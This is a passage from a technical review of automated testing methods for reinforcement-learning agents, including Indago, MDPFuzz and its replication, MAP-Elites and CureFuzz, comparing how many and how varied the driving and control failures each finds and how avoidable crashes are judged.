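|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling | – | – | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing | random | random | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Hill climbing | random | gradient | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Hill climbing | old failures | random | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Hill climbing | old failures | gradient | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | random | random | 6 | 2 | 6 |
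| Genetic algorithm | random | gradient | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Genetic algorithm | old failures | random | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Genetic algorithm | old failures | gradient | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella report as their main result that hill climbing, seeded with old failures and using gradients to guide mutation, found 50% more failures than sampling, with an average of 9 across the three agents compared to 6. The genetic algorithm averaged 24, but they recommend hill climbing because its failures were more varied.

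The results behind the 50% average differ widely between agents. In parking, hill climbing did no better than sampling. Biagiola and Tonella explain that parking has few constraints and few continuous parameters, so sampling can screen many candidates in five seconds. The humanoid has 47 continuous parameters, so sampling is less likely to find a good candidate by chance. On DonkeyCar, the generator has trouble producing valid tracks, so altering a valid one is quicker.

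Those rules also make the test harder for the agent. When Biagiola and Tonella dropped the requirements for three curves and a sharp bend, the genetic algorithm with random starts and random mutations found 3 failures instead of 6. The DonkeyCar failure rates therefore apply to tracks designed to be demanding.

Most of Indago's advantage depended on starting the search from old failures. With random starts, no setting found more than 8 failures in parking, where sampling found 13, and the best setting on DonkeyCar found 6, where sampling found 5. A search with random starts clearly beat sampling only on the humanoid. Gradient-guided mutation also helped much more when the search began from old failures. On DonkeyCar, it raised the genetic algorithm's count from 22 to 42 with those starts, but lowered it from 6 to 5 with random ones.

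### New failures and repeated ones

A search that starts from a known failure can also return it unchanged. Hill climbing keeps its seed if no mutation scores higher, and the classifier may score the seed very highly because it was trained on that same record. The 2023 failure counts include any such repeats.

Xu and colleagues later retested Indago's classifier and searches on the same three tasks and counted only new failures, excluding any configuration whose numbers all matched those of a recorded failure to four decimal places. The table shows their results per 50 configurations with a single classifier.

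| Search | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of a random pool | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Genetic algorithm from old failures | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Hill climbing from old failures | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |

In parking, both of Indago's searches still find more than twice as many failures as ranking. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm's large lead disappears and the algorithm finds almost no new failures, so many of the 42 failures it found in the original experiment were probably repeats. The two studies used training records of different sizes, so one study's counts cannot be converted exactly into the other's. Xu and colleagues' humanoid counts are also much higher, probably because they ran each configuration once and counted any fall.

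Replaying the old failures, which did so well in parking, also did about as well as hill climbing on DonkeyCar, finding 13 failures compared with hill climbing's 11. Biagiola and Tonella advise testers to use both replay and Indago, because the two often find different failures. They grouped similar failures into clusters and measured each cluster's purity, which is higher the more one method dominates the cluster. The average purity for hill climbing and replay was 68%, the value for a cluster with an 80:20 split. An even split would give 50%. With so few humanoid failures, though, some purity is inevitable, because a cluster with only one failure is always pure.

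### Measuring how varied the failures are

Biagiola and Tonella measured *input diversity* by clustering the configurations that caused failures, and *output diversity* by clustering the agent's behaviour during those failures. They represented behaviour by the car's path or the humanoid's height over time, and padded shorter recordings with zeros so that all were the same length.

In both cases they pooled the failures from all methods and grouped them with *k*-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of *k* cluster centres. They chose *k* using a score for how compact and well separated the clusters are, and accepted a larger *k* only if it improved that score by at least 20%.

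They then calculated two numbers for each method. Coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one of its failures. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread. If η*ᵢ* is the share of the method's failures in cluster *i*, the normalised entropy is

*H* = −Σ η*ᵢ* log₂ η*ᵢ* / log₂ *k*.

Suppose there are four clusters and a method finds 12 failures. With three failures in each cluster, coverage and entropy are both 100%. With nine in one cluster and one in each of the others, coverage is still 100% but entropy falls to 60%. If all 12 are in one cluster, coverage is 25% and entropy is zero.

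The reported diversity gains are relative increases in coverage. Averaged over the three agents, hill climbing covered 86% of the configuration clusters and sampling covered 48%, a gain of about 78% (Biagiola and Tonella give both 77% and 78%). Hill climbing covered 82% of the behaviour clusters and sampling covered 47%, a gain of 74%.

Part of this gain comes from finding more failures. On the humanoid, sampling found about one failure per 100 configurations, and a single failure can't cover more than one cluster. Parking gives the fairest comparison because both methods found 13 failures there, and hill climbing's were more varied. They covered all the configuration clusters, while sampling's covered half. The behaviour results were less clear. Hill climbing had significantly higher entropy than sampling (59% versus 23%), but the difference in coverage (66% versus 41%) was not statistically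 significant.

The number of failures found can be misleading, because many of them may be alike. In parking, the genetic algorithm found 27 failures, twice as many as hill climbing, but the entropy of their configurations was only 2%. On DonkeyCar, its configurations were spread almost evenly, with an entropy of 98%. But the entropy of the car's behaviour was 13%, so tracks that look different can apparently lead to similar crashes.

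The clusters are a rough substitute for distinct faults. A path recorded as positions follows the shape of the track, so two crashes with the same cause may fall into different clusters because they happened on different bends. Xu and colleagues instead recorded the DonkeyCar's distance from the centre line, which describes more directly how it leaves the road. Dynasto groups crashes by their sequence of events. Xu and colleagues also object to reporting a single *k*, because the comparison can depend on how finely the failures are divided. They repeated the comparison for every *k* from 2 to 40, and on DonkeyCar the leading method changed with *k*.

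### When the old failures stop working

Biagiola and Tonella trained three agents to test how well Indago works when old failures are poor seeds. One was the parking agent from the emptier car park, for which replay did no better than random testing. The others were a humanoid whose starting pose varied less and a DonkeyCar agent trained on gentler bends. After they removed the early episodes, the new parking agent had only 17 recorded failures and the DonkeyCar agent had 13. The humanoid still had 318, but replaying them hardly ever made the final agent fall.

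With so few failures, a classifier has little to learn from. Biagiola and Tonella therefore also trained a *regressor*, which predicts a continuous score instead of a pass or a failure, so it can learn from near misses. For DonkeyCar, the score was the car's largest distance from the centre of the track during an episode. For the humanoid, it was how close the robot came to falling, and for parking, it was the length of the episode. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant failure, then searched for configurations with low predicted scores.

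They used hill climbing with gradient-guided mutation and started from random configurations.

| Failures per 100 configurations | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Replay of old failures | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hill climbing with classifier | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hill climbing with regressor | 3 | 12 | 10 |

The regressor helped a lot with two agents but not at all with parking. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that episode length is a poor measure of difficulty there, because a long episode may only mean that the car started far from its spot. Whoever trains a regressor must therefore know the task well enough to define a useful score. The results show that Indago can work without old failures as seeds. However, the experiment did not include sampling, so it doesn't show whether hill climbing was better than scoring a random pool with the same regressor.

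### Indago-Nexus: rewarding a search for being different

Indago's score doesn't measure variety, so two searches can return nearly the same configuration. In October 2025, researchers at Delft University of Technology addressed this with Indago-Nexus, described in *The Pursuit of Diversity*. It keeps Indago's classifier, seeds from old failures and gradient-guided mutation, but its genetic algorithm has two objectives, the predicted probability of failure and the configuration's distance from those selected by earlier searches.

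The Delft researchers tried two ways to measure distance. The first takes the average straight-line distance to the selected configurations. The second compresses the configurations to fewer dimensions, clusters them and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Both use only the configuration, so the search still needs no simulation.

With two objectives there may be no single best candidate. Suppose candidate A has a predicted risk of 0.95 and a distance of 0.2, B has 0.85 and 1.5, and C has 0.80 and 1.0. B is better than C on both objectives, so the algorithm ranks it higher. Neither A nor B is better than the other on both, so both stay in the *Pareto front*. When the search stagnates or reaches 50 generations, Indago-Nexus adds one configuration from the front to its archive, either the one with the highest predicted risk (here A) or the *knee point*, the best compromise between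 the objectives. The next search measures distance from the enlarged archive, so a near-copy of an earlier choice scores poorly on distance.

The main comparison used the knee point and straight-line distance, and the baseline was Indago's genetic algorithm with old failures and gradient-guided mutation. The table shows medians from 50 runs. A "unique failure" here is a cluster of similar behaviour that contains at least one failure.

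| Measure | Tool | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique failures | Indago | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| | Indago-Nexus | 7 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Entropy of configurations | Indago | 0% | 29% | 62% |
| | Indago-Nexus | 64% | 0% | 57% |
| Entropy of behaviour | Indago | 49% | 0% | 34% |
| | Indago-Nexus | 62% | 0% | 72% |

Indago-Nexus found 40% more unique failures in parking and 83% more on DonkeyCar. In parking it found about a third fewer failures overall, 10 compared with 14.5. It did no better on the humanoid, where both tools found so few failures that there was little to diversify. The DonkeyCar results also varied widely, with the middle half of the runs spanning a range of six unique failures, more than the median.

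The Delft researchers favour the knee point, but their results don't support it as a general rule. In parking, the knee point found about 7 unique failures, while choosing the highest predicted risk found 3 or 4. In DonkeyCar, the highest-risk choice found 6 and the knee point found 5 or 5.5.

They also report that Indago-Nexus reached its first failure sooner than Indago, by 18% in parking, 36% on the humanoid and 67% on DonkeyCar. Indago's times hardly varied from run to run, which suggests that a fixed time limit determined them. Indago-Nexus stops a search that is no longer improving, and this rule alone could explain much of the time saved. Some DonkeyCar runs also used a different computer, where they finished considerably faster, so the 67% is particularly uncertain.

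In Xu and colleagues' parking tests, Indago-Nexus found 5.7 new failures per 50 configurations, about the same as the 5.4 found by Indago's genetic algorithm with a single classifier. Averaging the scores of ten classifiers raised the genetic algorithm's result to 11.2. A better predictor therefore appears to help find more new failures than a second objective does.

Other work has also focused on the predictor. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, used a Bayesian neural network, which also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. In May 2026 an extension of Indago-Nexus compared five kinds of predictor on the same three tasks, and Xu and colleagues reported that the best kind varied by task.

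## MDPFuzz: mutating traffic scenes in CARLA, and the study that repeated it

Uesato and colleagues' search and Indago both need the agent's training record. Pang and colleagues built MDPFuzz for testers who don't have that record. MDPFuzz needs only the states the agent passes through and the total reward of each rollout, but it has to simulate every configuration it tries. "MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

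### Fuzzing a program and fuzzing an agent

Fuzzing began as a way to test ordinary software. A fuzzer takes a few valid inputs, such as image files for an image viewer, makes small random changes to them and runs the program on each altered copy to see whether it crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program's code run on each input. If a mutated input reaches new code, the fuzzer saves it and mutates it further, so the search gradually reaches code that purely random inputs would seldom run.

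A neural network performs much the same calculations for every input, so code coverage can't show whether a test has tried anything new. MDPFuzz uses the sequence of states in the rollout instead. It works as follows:

1. Draw random initial configurations for two hours and put them in a pool.
2. Run the agent from each configuration twice, once unchanged and once after a small random change. The difference in total reward, divided by the size of the change, is the configuration's *sensitivity*.
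3. Pick a configuration from the pool with probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. Mutate it and run the agent from the result.
5. If the agent crashes, record the mutant as a failure. Otherwise, add the mutant to the pool if its reward was lower than its parent's or its sequence of states was unfamiliar.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 12 hours.

In the braking example, suppose a crash lowers the reward of the agent with the half-second delay by 100 points. With a gap of 76 m, the agent stops in time. If the random change shortens the gap by 2 m, the agent crashes, and the sensitivity is about 50 points per metre. With a gap of 200 m, the same change hardly affects the reward. MDPFuzz therefore tends to mutate configurations near the edge of the failure region. But it tries only one random change per configuration, so if that change lengthens the 76 m gap, the sensitivity is close to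 zero and MDPFuzz will seldom pick the configuration.

MDPFuzz adds a mutant that causes a crash to its list of failures but not to the pool, so it doesn't use the crashes it finds as starting points. Indago, by contrast, got its best results from searches that began at old failures.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a rollout is

Comparing a new rollout with every earlier one soon becomes too slow. In Pang and colleagues' CARLA test, it took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored rollouts. They instead estimate how densely the earlier rollouts fill the space of possible state sequences. Because the next state depends only on the current one, the density of a whole sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … breaks down into single steps:

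*p*(*s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …) = *p*(*s*₀) × ∏ₜ *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ).

Each fraction is the density of the next state given the current one, so MDPFuzz needs to estimate only two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states.

It makes both with a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes a set of points as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. In CARLA, a state consists of 17 numbers, so each state is a point in a 17-dimensional space. A cloud is densest at its centre and thins out in every direction. The model adds up *K* clouds,

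*p*(*s*) = φ₁*N*₁(*s*) + φ₂*N*₂(*s*) + … + φ*ₖNₖ*(*s*),

where each *N* is one cloud, with its own centre and shape, and each φ is that cloud's weight. Pang and colleagues use ten clouds. As unfamiliar rollouts come in, MDPFuzz adjusts the clouds by updating running averages, without going back over old data. Scoring a rollout takes 0.25 seconds, however many came before it.

MDPFuzz counts a rollout as unfamiliar if its density is below 0.01. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a rollout has a density of 0.008, so MDPFuzz keeps its configuration and updates the model. The update raises the density at that point to 0.048, and similar rollouts no longer count as unfamiliar.

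The multiplication makes this measure unstable. Densities, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, so the product can become very large as well as very small. In a rollout of 100 states, 99 fractions equal to 1.2 multiply to about 70 million, while 99 fractions equal to 0.8 multiply to less than a billionth. The later replication found that most values were close to either zero or infinity, so the score mostly sorts rollouts into two groups instead of grading them.

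### The crashes in CARLA

Pang and colleagues tested two agents that drive using camera images. One was the reinforcement-learning agent from their experiment with forced steering errors. The other had learned by imitation and ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard at the time. Each scene contained 100 vehicles, including the agent's own, and MDPFuzz changed their starting positions and angles slightly. CARLA rejected invalid placements.

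| Agent | Frames per rollout | Mutations in 12 hours | Crashes | Crashes per 100 mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,587 | 164 | 4.6 |
| Imitation learning | 200 | 3,160 | 89 | 2.8 |

These rates don't show which agent is safer. The rollouts differed in length, and each search followed the weaknesses of its own agent.

In one of the crashes, the reinforcement-learning agent's car starts at rest, touching nothing. The agent accelerates without adjusting the steering and drives straight into a fence five seconds after the start. It could have avoided the crash by turning left, reversing or staying still. It is less clear how often a car on a real road would start in such a position. CARLA's check can reject invalid placements but doesn't estimate the likelihood of valid ones.

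Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz only with a version that ignored density and kept mutants solely for lowering the reward. They reported that the version with density found more crashes for every agent. They did not run random testing as a baseline, so the 164 crashes alone don't show that the search was better than chance.

The steering experiment roughly indicates the random failure rate. None of its 1,000 random runs with a single altered frame ended in a collision, so by the 3/*n* rule the reinforcement-learning agent's random failure rate was probably below 0.3%, unless the researchers had already removed configurations that led to crashes. A rate of 4.6% would be at least 15 times as high.

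### Running the original code again

Quentin Mazouni and three colleagues repeated the evaluation in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*. They found that the published code differed from the published algorithm in two important ways. It capped every fraction in the density formula at 1, and it updated the models with only a small part of each rollout. Pang and colleagues told them this was a good trade-off between speed and accuracy.

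The replicators also found bugs in two of the other tasks. In a game where three agents must avoid one another, the pool stored each rollout's final state instead of its initial configuration, and the code computed the small changes needed to measure sensitivity but never applied them. In the walking robot task, about one mutation in five left the configuration unchanged.

The version without density was missing for every task except the walking robot, where the code still calculated the density and then ignored it. The replicators suspect that Pang and colleagues ran their whole comparison this way. If so, the version without density spent part of its 12 hours on unneeded calculations, and the comparison made density look more useful than it was.

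The replicators fixed the bugs, added the missing versions, and ran MDPFuzz with and without density on the four tasks they examined. The version without density found more failures in three of them. Density helped only in CARLA, even though calculating it slowed testing. The version without density needed only 16 hours to run as many tests there as the version with density ran in the full 24 hours allowed.

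### The new implementation

The replicators then reimplemented MDPFuzz, following the published algorithm exactly. They added three tasks and random testing, and gave every method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed time. Fixing the number of tests removed the simpler version's speed advantage, but that version still found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz in every task, including 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task.

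Density helped in CARLA with the original code and hurt with the new code. Speed can't explain the reversal, because the simpler version lost when its speed should have helped it and won when speed made no difference. The capped fractions and partial updates in the original code may have made its density measure more useful, but nobody has tested this. Chance could also explain the reversal, because the replicators ran each CARLA experiment only three times and some of the simulator's behavior is random and outside a tester's control, such as which way other vehicles turn at junctions.

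The parameters don't appear to be the cause. The replicators tried 20 combinations of the number of clouds and the update speed, as well as three density thresholds, and no setting was consistently best. They advise leaving density out because it adds complexity without a reliable benefit.

Fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, including CARLA, whether or not it used density. The rest of the method, which selects sensitive configurations and keeps mutants that lower the reward, therefore seems to work, at least for finding many failures.

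A method can find many failures without finding many kinds of failure. The replicators plotted the failures from each method on a two-dimensional map that places similar configurations close together. In CARLA, the failures from random testing were spread widely, while those from fuzzing formed clusters in areas that random testing covered less. The map is weak evidence about variety, because each CARLA configuration consists of 406 numbers and reducing them to two dimensions distorts most of the distances between configurations.

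### A complete map of one failure region

Fuzzing did no better than random testing in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent has to land a spacecraft. With the landscape fixed, the initial configuration is only two numbers between −1,000 and 1,000, the horizontal and vertical components of the force that pushes the craft at the start.

This is simple enough to map, so the replicators ran the agent from four million evenly spaced configurations, equivalent to a 2,000 by 2,000 grid. The agent failed from about 0.5% of them, or roughly 20,000. At that rate, 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures.

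The map showed that failures were concentrated in certain regions, especially in one corner, which a good search should have found. The replicators had suspected that failures were scattered evenly, which would have left a search with no pattern to exploit. They concluded instead that the tie revealed a limitation of exploring by mutation, but did not investigate the cause.

One possible cause is the rule that keeps new crashes out of the pool. A configuration just outside a failure region can produce many failing mutants, but the search never mutates them to get further into the region. If the mutations are small, the search would then stay near the edge of a region it had already found.

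Results from another kind of search fit this explanation. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tested a Lunar Lander agent over the same range of forces with the same budget of 5,000 tests. MDPFuzz again only matched random testing, but MAP-Elites, which saves configurations that cause failures and mutates them, found up to 206% more failures than random testing. MAP-Elites also differs from MDPFuzz in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that a guided search can find more failures than random testing in Lunar Lander.

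### What the map means for driving

Lunar Lander was by far the hardest of the replicators' seven tasks because its agent rarely failed. Rare failures are also the main reason to use a guided search on a driving agent. A fuzzer that beats random testing on an agent with many weaknesses may lose its advantage on a better one, so a tester can't assume the CARLA result will carry over.

No one could check this with a map in the full CARLA task, because trying just two values for each of the 406 numbers would take 2⁴⁰⁶ rollouts, a number with 123 digits. Pang and colleagues' CARLA runs also took about 12 seconds per mutation, so even a map of two numbers with four million points would take a year and a half on one machine.

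A coarser map is feasible. If a tester varied only the gap to the car ahead and the initial speed, a 100-by-100 grid would take about 33 hours at the same pace. The tester could then check which parts of the failure region a search reaches before relying on it in a larger space. Missing parts of the region would be a clear warning about the search, although reaching them all wouldn't guarantee that it works with 100 vehicles.

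The lander result covers only one agent, one fixed landscape and one way of mutating the configuration, and such details can reverse a comparison. In a game where the agent drives a taxi around a grid, MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing in the replication but 27% fewer in Mazouni and colleagues' study, which used somewhat different mutation rules.

### Searching for different failures

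MAP-Elites is a *quality diversity* method, which means it looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. For testing, the "best" configuration is the one with the lowest reward. The tester chooses two features of the agent's behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid, here 50 by 50. In Lunar Lander, the features were the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. The search mutates configurations already in the grid, runs the agent from each new one, and places it in the cell that matches the agent's behaviour. Each cell keeps only its lowest-reward configuration.

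Suppose one configuration leads to a fast touchdown on the left with a reward of −50 and another to a slow touchdown on the right with a reward of −20. A search for the lowest reward would favor the first. MAP-Elites keeps both because they belong in different cells.

Mazouni and colleagues also tested *novelty search*, which searches only for new behaviour and does not use reward. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing did.

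| Method | Lunar Lander | Walking robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | about equal | +17% | −27% |
| Novelty search | up to +152% | +56% | −23% |
| MAP-Elites | up to +206% | +30% | +12% |

Only MAP-Elites beat random testing in all three tasks. In Lunar Lander, its failures also filled 189% more cells of the behaviour grid than those from random testing, but in the other two tasks they filled no more.

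Filling more cells doesn't necessarily mean finding more distinct faults. In Lunar Lander, the failures that MAP-Elites found had more similar final states than those from random testing. The search used features that described the touchdown, so it produced variety there. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the terrain.

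The choice of features also affects how many failures a search finds. For the walking robot, novelty search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair of features and about 20% fewer with another. MAP-Elites found more than random testing with all four pairs tested. None of these tasks involved traffic, so someone testing a driving agent would first have to choose suitable features, such as the speed at impact and the distance from the lane centre.

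### CureFuzz and the missing baseline

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz as an improvement on MDPFuzz. CureFuzz replaces the density formula with a measure of "curiosity" based on two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce the first network's output for every state that comes up in testing. The trained network's error is small for familiar states and large for unfamiliar ones. CureFuzz measures a rollout's novelty by its average error.

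He and colleagues tested CureFuzz on the same two CARLA agents as Pang and colleagues. It found an average of 295 crashes for the reinforcement-learning agent, compared with 120 for MDPFuzz, and 181 for the imitation-learning agent, compared with 86. Without its curiosity measure, CureFuzz found only 46 and 53 respectively, which suggests that novelty helps in CARLA, contrary to the replication's result for density.

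These comparisons used the original MDPFuzz code and again omitted random testing, so it is hard to tell whether CureFuzz was good or its competitors were weak. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024), which uses a large language model to guide the search, included random testing in its other tasks but not in CARLA. The stated reason is that CARLA's map restricts where vehicles can stand, so their positions had to come from a prepared library of scenes. Drawing scenes at random from that library would still have provided a baseline.

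Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, supplied the missing comparison. They gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each and repeated every experiment five times. For MDPFuzz they used an updated version that took account of the replication. The other three fuzzers, besides CureFuzz, were:

- QDFuzz, their name for Mazouni and colleagues' quality-diversity approach
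- G-Model, which generates new configurations with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators
- SeqDivFuzz, which stops a rollout early if its states resemble those of earlier rollouts

Each of their CARLA configurations consisted of 66 numbers describing the route, the weather and the vehicles. The agent, called Roach, failed if it collided or did not reach its destination in time. It failed in 7.2% of random configurations, a much higher rate than the Lunar Lander agent's. The last two columns give the number of groups of similar configurations and the number of groups of similar behaviour among the failures.

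| Method | Rollouts | Failures | Groups of configurations | Groups of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,377 | 157 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated | 1,909 | 291 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2,217 | 140 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2,380 | 188 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2,067 | 77 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2,175 | 195 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

CureFuzz and MDPFuzz ranked in the opposite order from the one He and colleagues reported, and CureFuzz found slightly fewer failures than random testing. The agent, the code and the definition of failure had all changed, so this doesn't prove the earlier numbers wrong, only that they don't carry over to another driving agent.

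Kang and colleagues conclude that MDPFuzz finds the most failures. The statistics support this across their three tasks combined, but the lead in CARLA alone is uncertain. MDPFuzz averaged 134 more failures there than random testing, and the standard deviation across its five runs was larger, at about 160.

The difference in variety is much clearer. MDPFuzz's failures always fell into two groups of behaviour, while those from random testing fell into about six. This agrees with the wider spread the replicators saw on their flat map. A developer who used only MDPFuzz would have had nearly twice as many failures to study but might have missed most of the ways the agent fails. The configurations that caused failures also hardly overlapped between methods, and Kang and colleagues recommend combining several fuzzers. As with Indago's DonkeyCar tracks, though, different configurations can lead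 to similar crashes.

In *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) try to combine both aims in a single search. They divide the space of configurations into cells and record how many tests and failures each one has had. The search mutates sensitive configurations while recent tests keep producing failures. When failures become rare, it moves to untested cells, preferably those next to cells with high failure rates. Across five agents, including two in CARLA, it found 56% more failures on average than earlier methods. The method still uses MDPFuzz's density formula to recognise new behaviour, but the overall gain doesn't show whether the formula contributes anything.

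### Does fixing the failures make the agent safer?

Pang and colleagues used the crashes they found to retrain the aircraft collision-avoidance system. When they ran MDPFuzz on it again, the number of crashes fell from 139 to 29, while the average reward on 3,000 random configurations stayed the same. They did not try this with the reinforcement-learning driver, which takes 57 days to train.

Testing a repaired agent with the same fuzzer that supplied its retraining examples can hide a decline in overall performance. Kang and colleagues retrained a walking robot on failures that QDFuzz had found. QDFuzz then found 41.5% fewer failures, but random testing found 15% more than before and MDPFuzz found 31% more. On a separate set of 1,000 random configurations, the robot's failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%.

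Only the failures from SeqDivFuzz reduced the count for all six methods, even though SeqDivFuzz had found about a hundred failures and MDPFuzz nearly 12,000. So the number of failures found is a poor guide to their value for repair. Kang and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment in CARLA because the training would have taken more than a month.

### Separating faults from impossible tests

A fuzzer that pushes the reward down may find configurations that no agent could handle. To exclude these, Kang and colleagues ran a second, more reliable agent from each configuration and counted a failure only if the second agent succeeded, which proves that the failure was avoidable. This also discarded every failure that the two agents shared, even if a careful human driver would have avoided it. Their second CARLA agent had weaknesses of its own, since it failed from 2.5% of random configurations.

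*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses several agents, but to choose which of a fuzzer's configurations to keep. It selects those that challenge many agents, so that developers can reuse the tests on future ones. Taken to the extreme, this favours configurations that defeat every agent, which Kang and colleagues' check would remove. Such a test could expose a weakness the agents share, or it could be impossible to pass.

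DELTA, a tool from *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), runs CureFuzz and records what the agent under test does. It then trains a second agent, the challenger, on those records and looks for configurations where the challenger earns more reward than the agent under test. This reveals missed opportunities as well as crashes. DELTA found an average of 2,518 such cases per task across five control and walking tasks, but by default it counts any difference in reward, however small, so most of them need not be dangerous. It has no published results for driving.

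*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, by Eniser, Lin and colleagues, describes another approach, which needs no second agent. It compares the agent's performance on each configuration with its performance on an easier version, where any solution to the original would still work. If the agent does worse on the easier version, it has made an avoidable mistake. In the braking example, a longer gap is easier, so an agent that stops from 76 m but crashes from 80 m could have avoided the crash by doing what it did at 76 m.

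This test detects inconsistent driving, so it can miss driving that is consistently poor. An agent that always reacts half a second late never does worse when it starts with a longer gap, so the comparison reveals no fault, even though some of the agent's crashes are avoidable.

Eniser and colleagues also used the faulty configurations as starting points during training, and tested this in six tasks, two of which were simple driving scenes. On a highway, the resulting agents had substantially fewer faults than conventionally trained agents with similar rewards. At an intersection the results were mixed, and in one range of rewards these agents had more faults.

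## Dynasto: varying the start against an adversary vehicle

Unavoidable crashes are more likely when the tester also controls another car during the rollout, because the simplest way for that car to cause a crash is to drive into the agent. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a vehicle that loses control and hits the automated one.

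Testers therefore need a rule for which crashes to count. A *valid failure* is a crash that a competent driver could have avoided and that was not caused by another vehicle behaving implausibly. A crash can meet the first condition but not the second, since a good driver can sometimes avoid a car that behaves outrageously. Two earlier lines of work focused on whether the crash was avoidable, while Dynasto, which Humeniuk and colleagues published in March 2026, focuses on what the other vehicle did.

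### Rewinding the crash

*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that tests whether a crash was avoidable. After a crash, the tool rewinds the simulation by two seconds and runs it again with a different plan for the car under test. The other cars respond to the new plan instead of repeating their old paths. If the second run ends safely, the crash was avoidable. The researchers took the two-second figure from research on human reaction times, and they kept the rewind short because an earlier restart could lead to a completely different scene.

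The car under test followed written rules, not a learned policy. It used a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. It had to cross an intersection without traffic lights alongside two cars that followed learned policies. Nishiyama and colleagues prepared a set of 50 policies that behaved differently from each other and a second set of 50 that behaved alike. They ran each policy from 300 slightly different initial configurations, giving 15,000 rollouts per set in each traffic scene.

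After each crash, the tool tried 100 combinations of the planner's three adjustable settings. If none helped, a separate collision-avoiding agent took over the car.

| Scene | Other cars' policies | Crashes | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the other agent | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | alike | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
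| Car crosses from the side | alike | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The tool found no way to avoid 134 of the 511 crashes, or about a quarter. In some of these, another car left its course and drove straight at the car under test. One of the avoidable crashes revealed a fault in the planner. When the car in front stopped suddenly in a bend, the planner braked but then accelerated again, because it checked for other cars within too narrow an angle. A wider angle should have prevented the crash, but it could also change how the planner drives elsewhere.

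As with Kang and colleagues' second CARLA agent, an unsuccessful rerun doesn't prove that a crash was unavoidable. At each step the collision-avoiding agent picked the safest of 30 random actions, using risk estimates learned from a car that drove at random. A better agent might have avoided some of the 134 crashes.

The simulated cars were slow, and the one under test could stop from its top speed of 2 m/s within the two-second rewind. At motorway speed, two seconds can be too short. If the late-braking agent from the earlier example starts 70 m from the stopped car, it is only 24 m away two seconds before impact and needs 29 m to stop. The tool would classify that crash as unavoidable, although prompt braking at the start would have prevented it.

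### Starts that leave little room to drive

A tester can instead choose initial configurations from which an escape is known to exist. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (2018), Althoff and Lutz did this by calculating the *drivable area*, the part of the road that the car can occupy at a given moment and still have a way to avoid every collision until the end of the scene. Their method shifts the vehicles' starting positions and speeds until almost none of this area is left. In the braking example, it would shrink the gap towards 62.5 m, where a driver who brakes promptly can only just stop and the late-braking agent crashes.

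Let *aₖ* be the drivable area at time step *k*, and let *rₖ* be the small area the tester wants to leave. The method looks for the start that minimises

Σₖ *wₖ*(*aₖ* − *rₖ*)²,

where the weights *wₖ* allow the tester to emphasise some moments over others. It changes each starting value slightly, measures the effect on the area and assumes that larger changes have proportionally larger effects. A standard solver can then calculate the best combination of changes. If that combination leaves no drivable area at all, the method halves a change repeatedly until some area returns.

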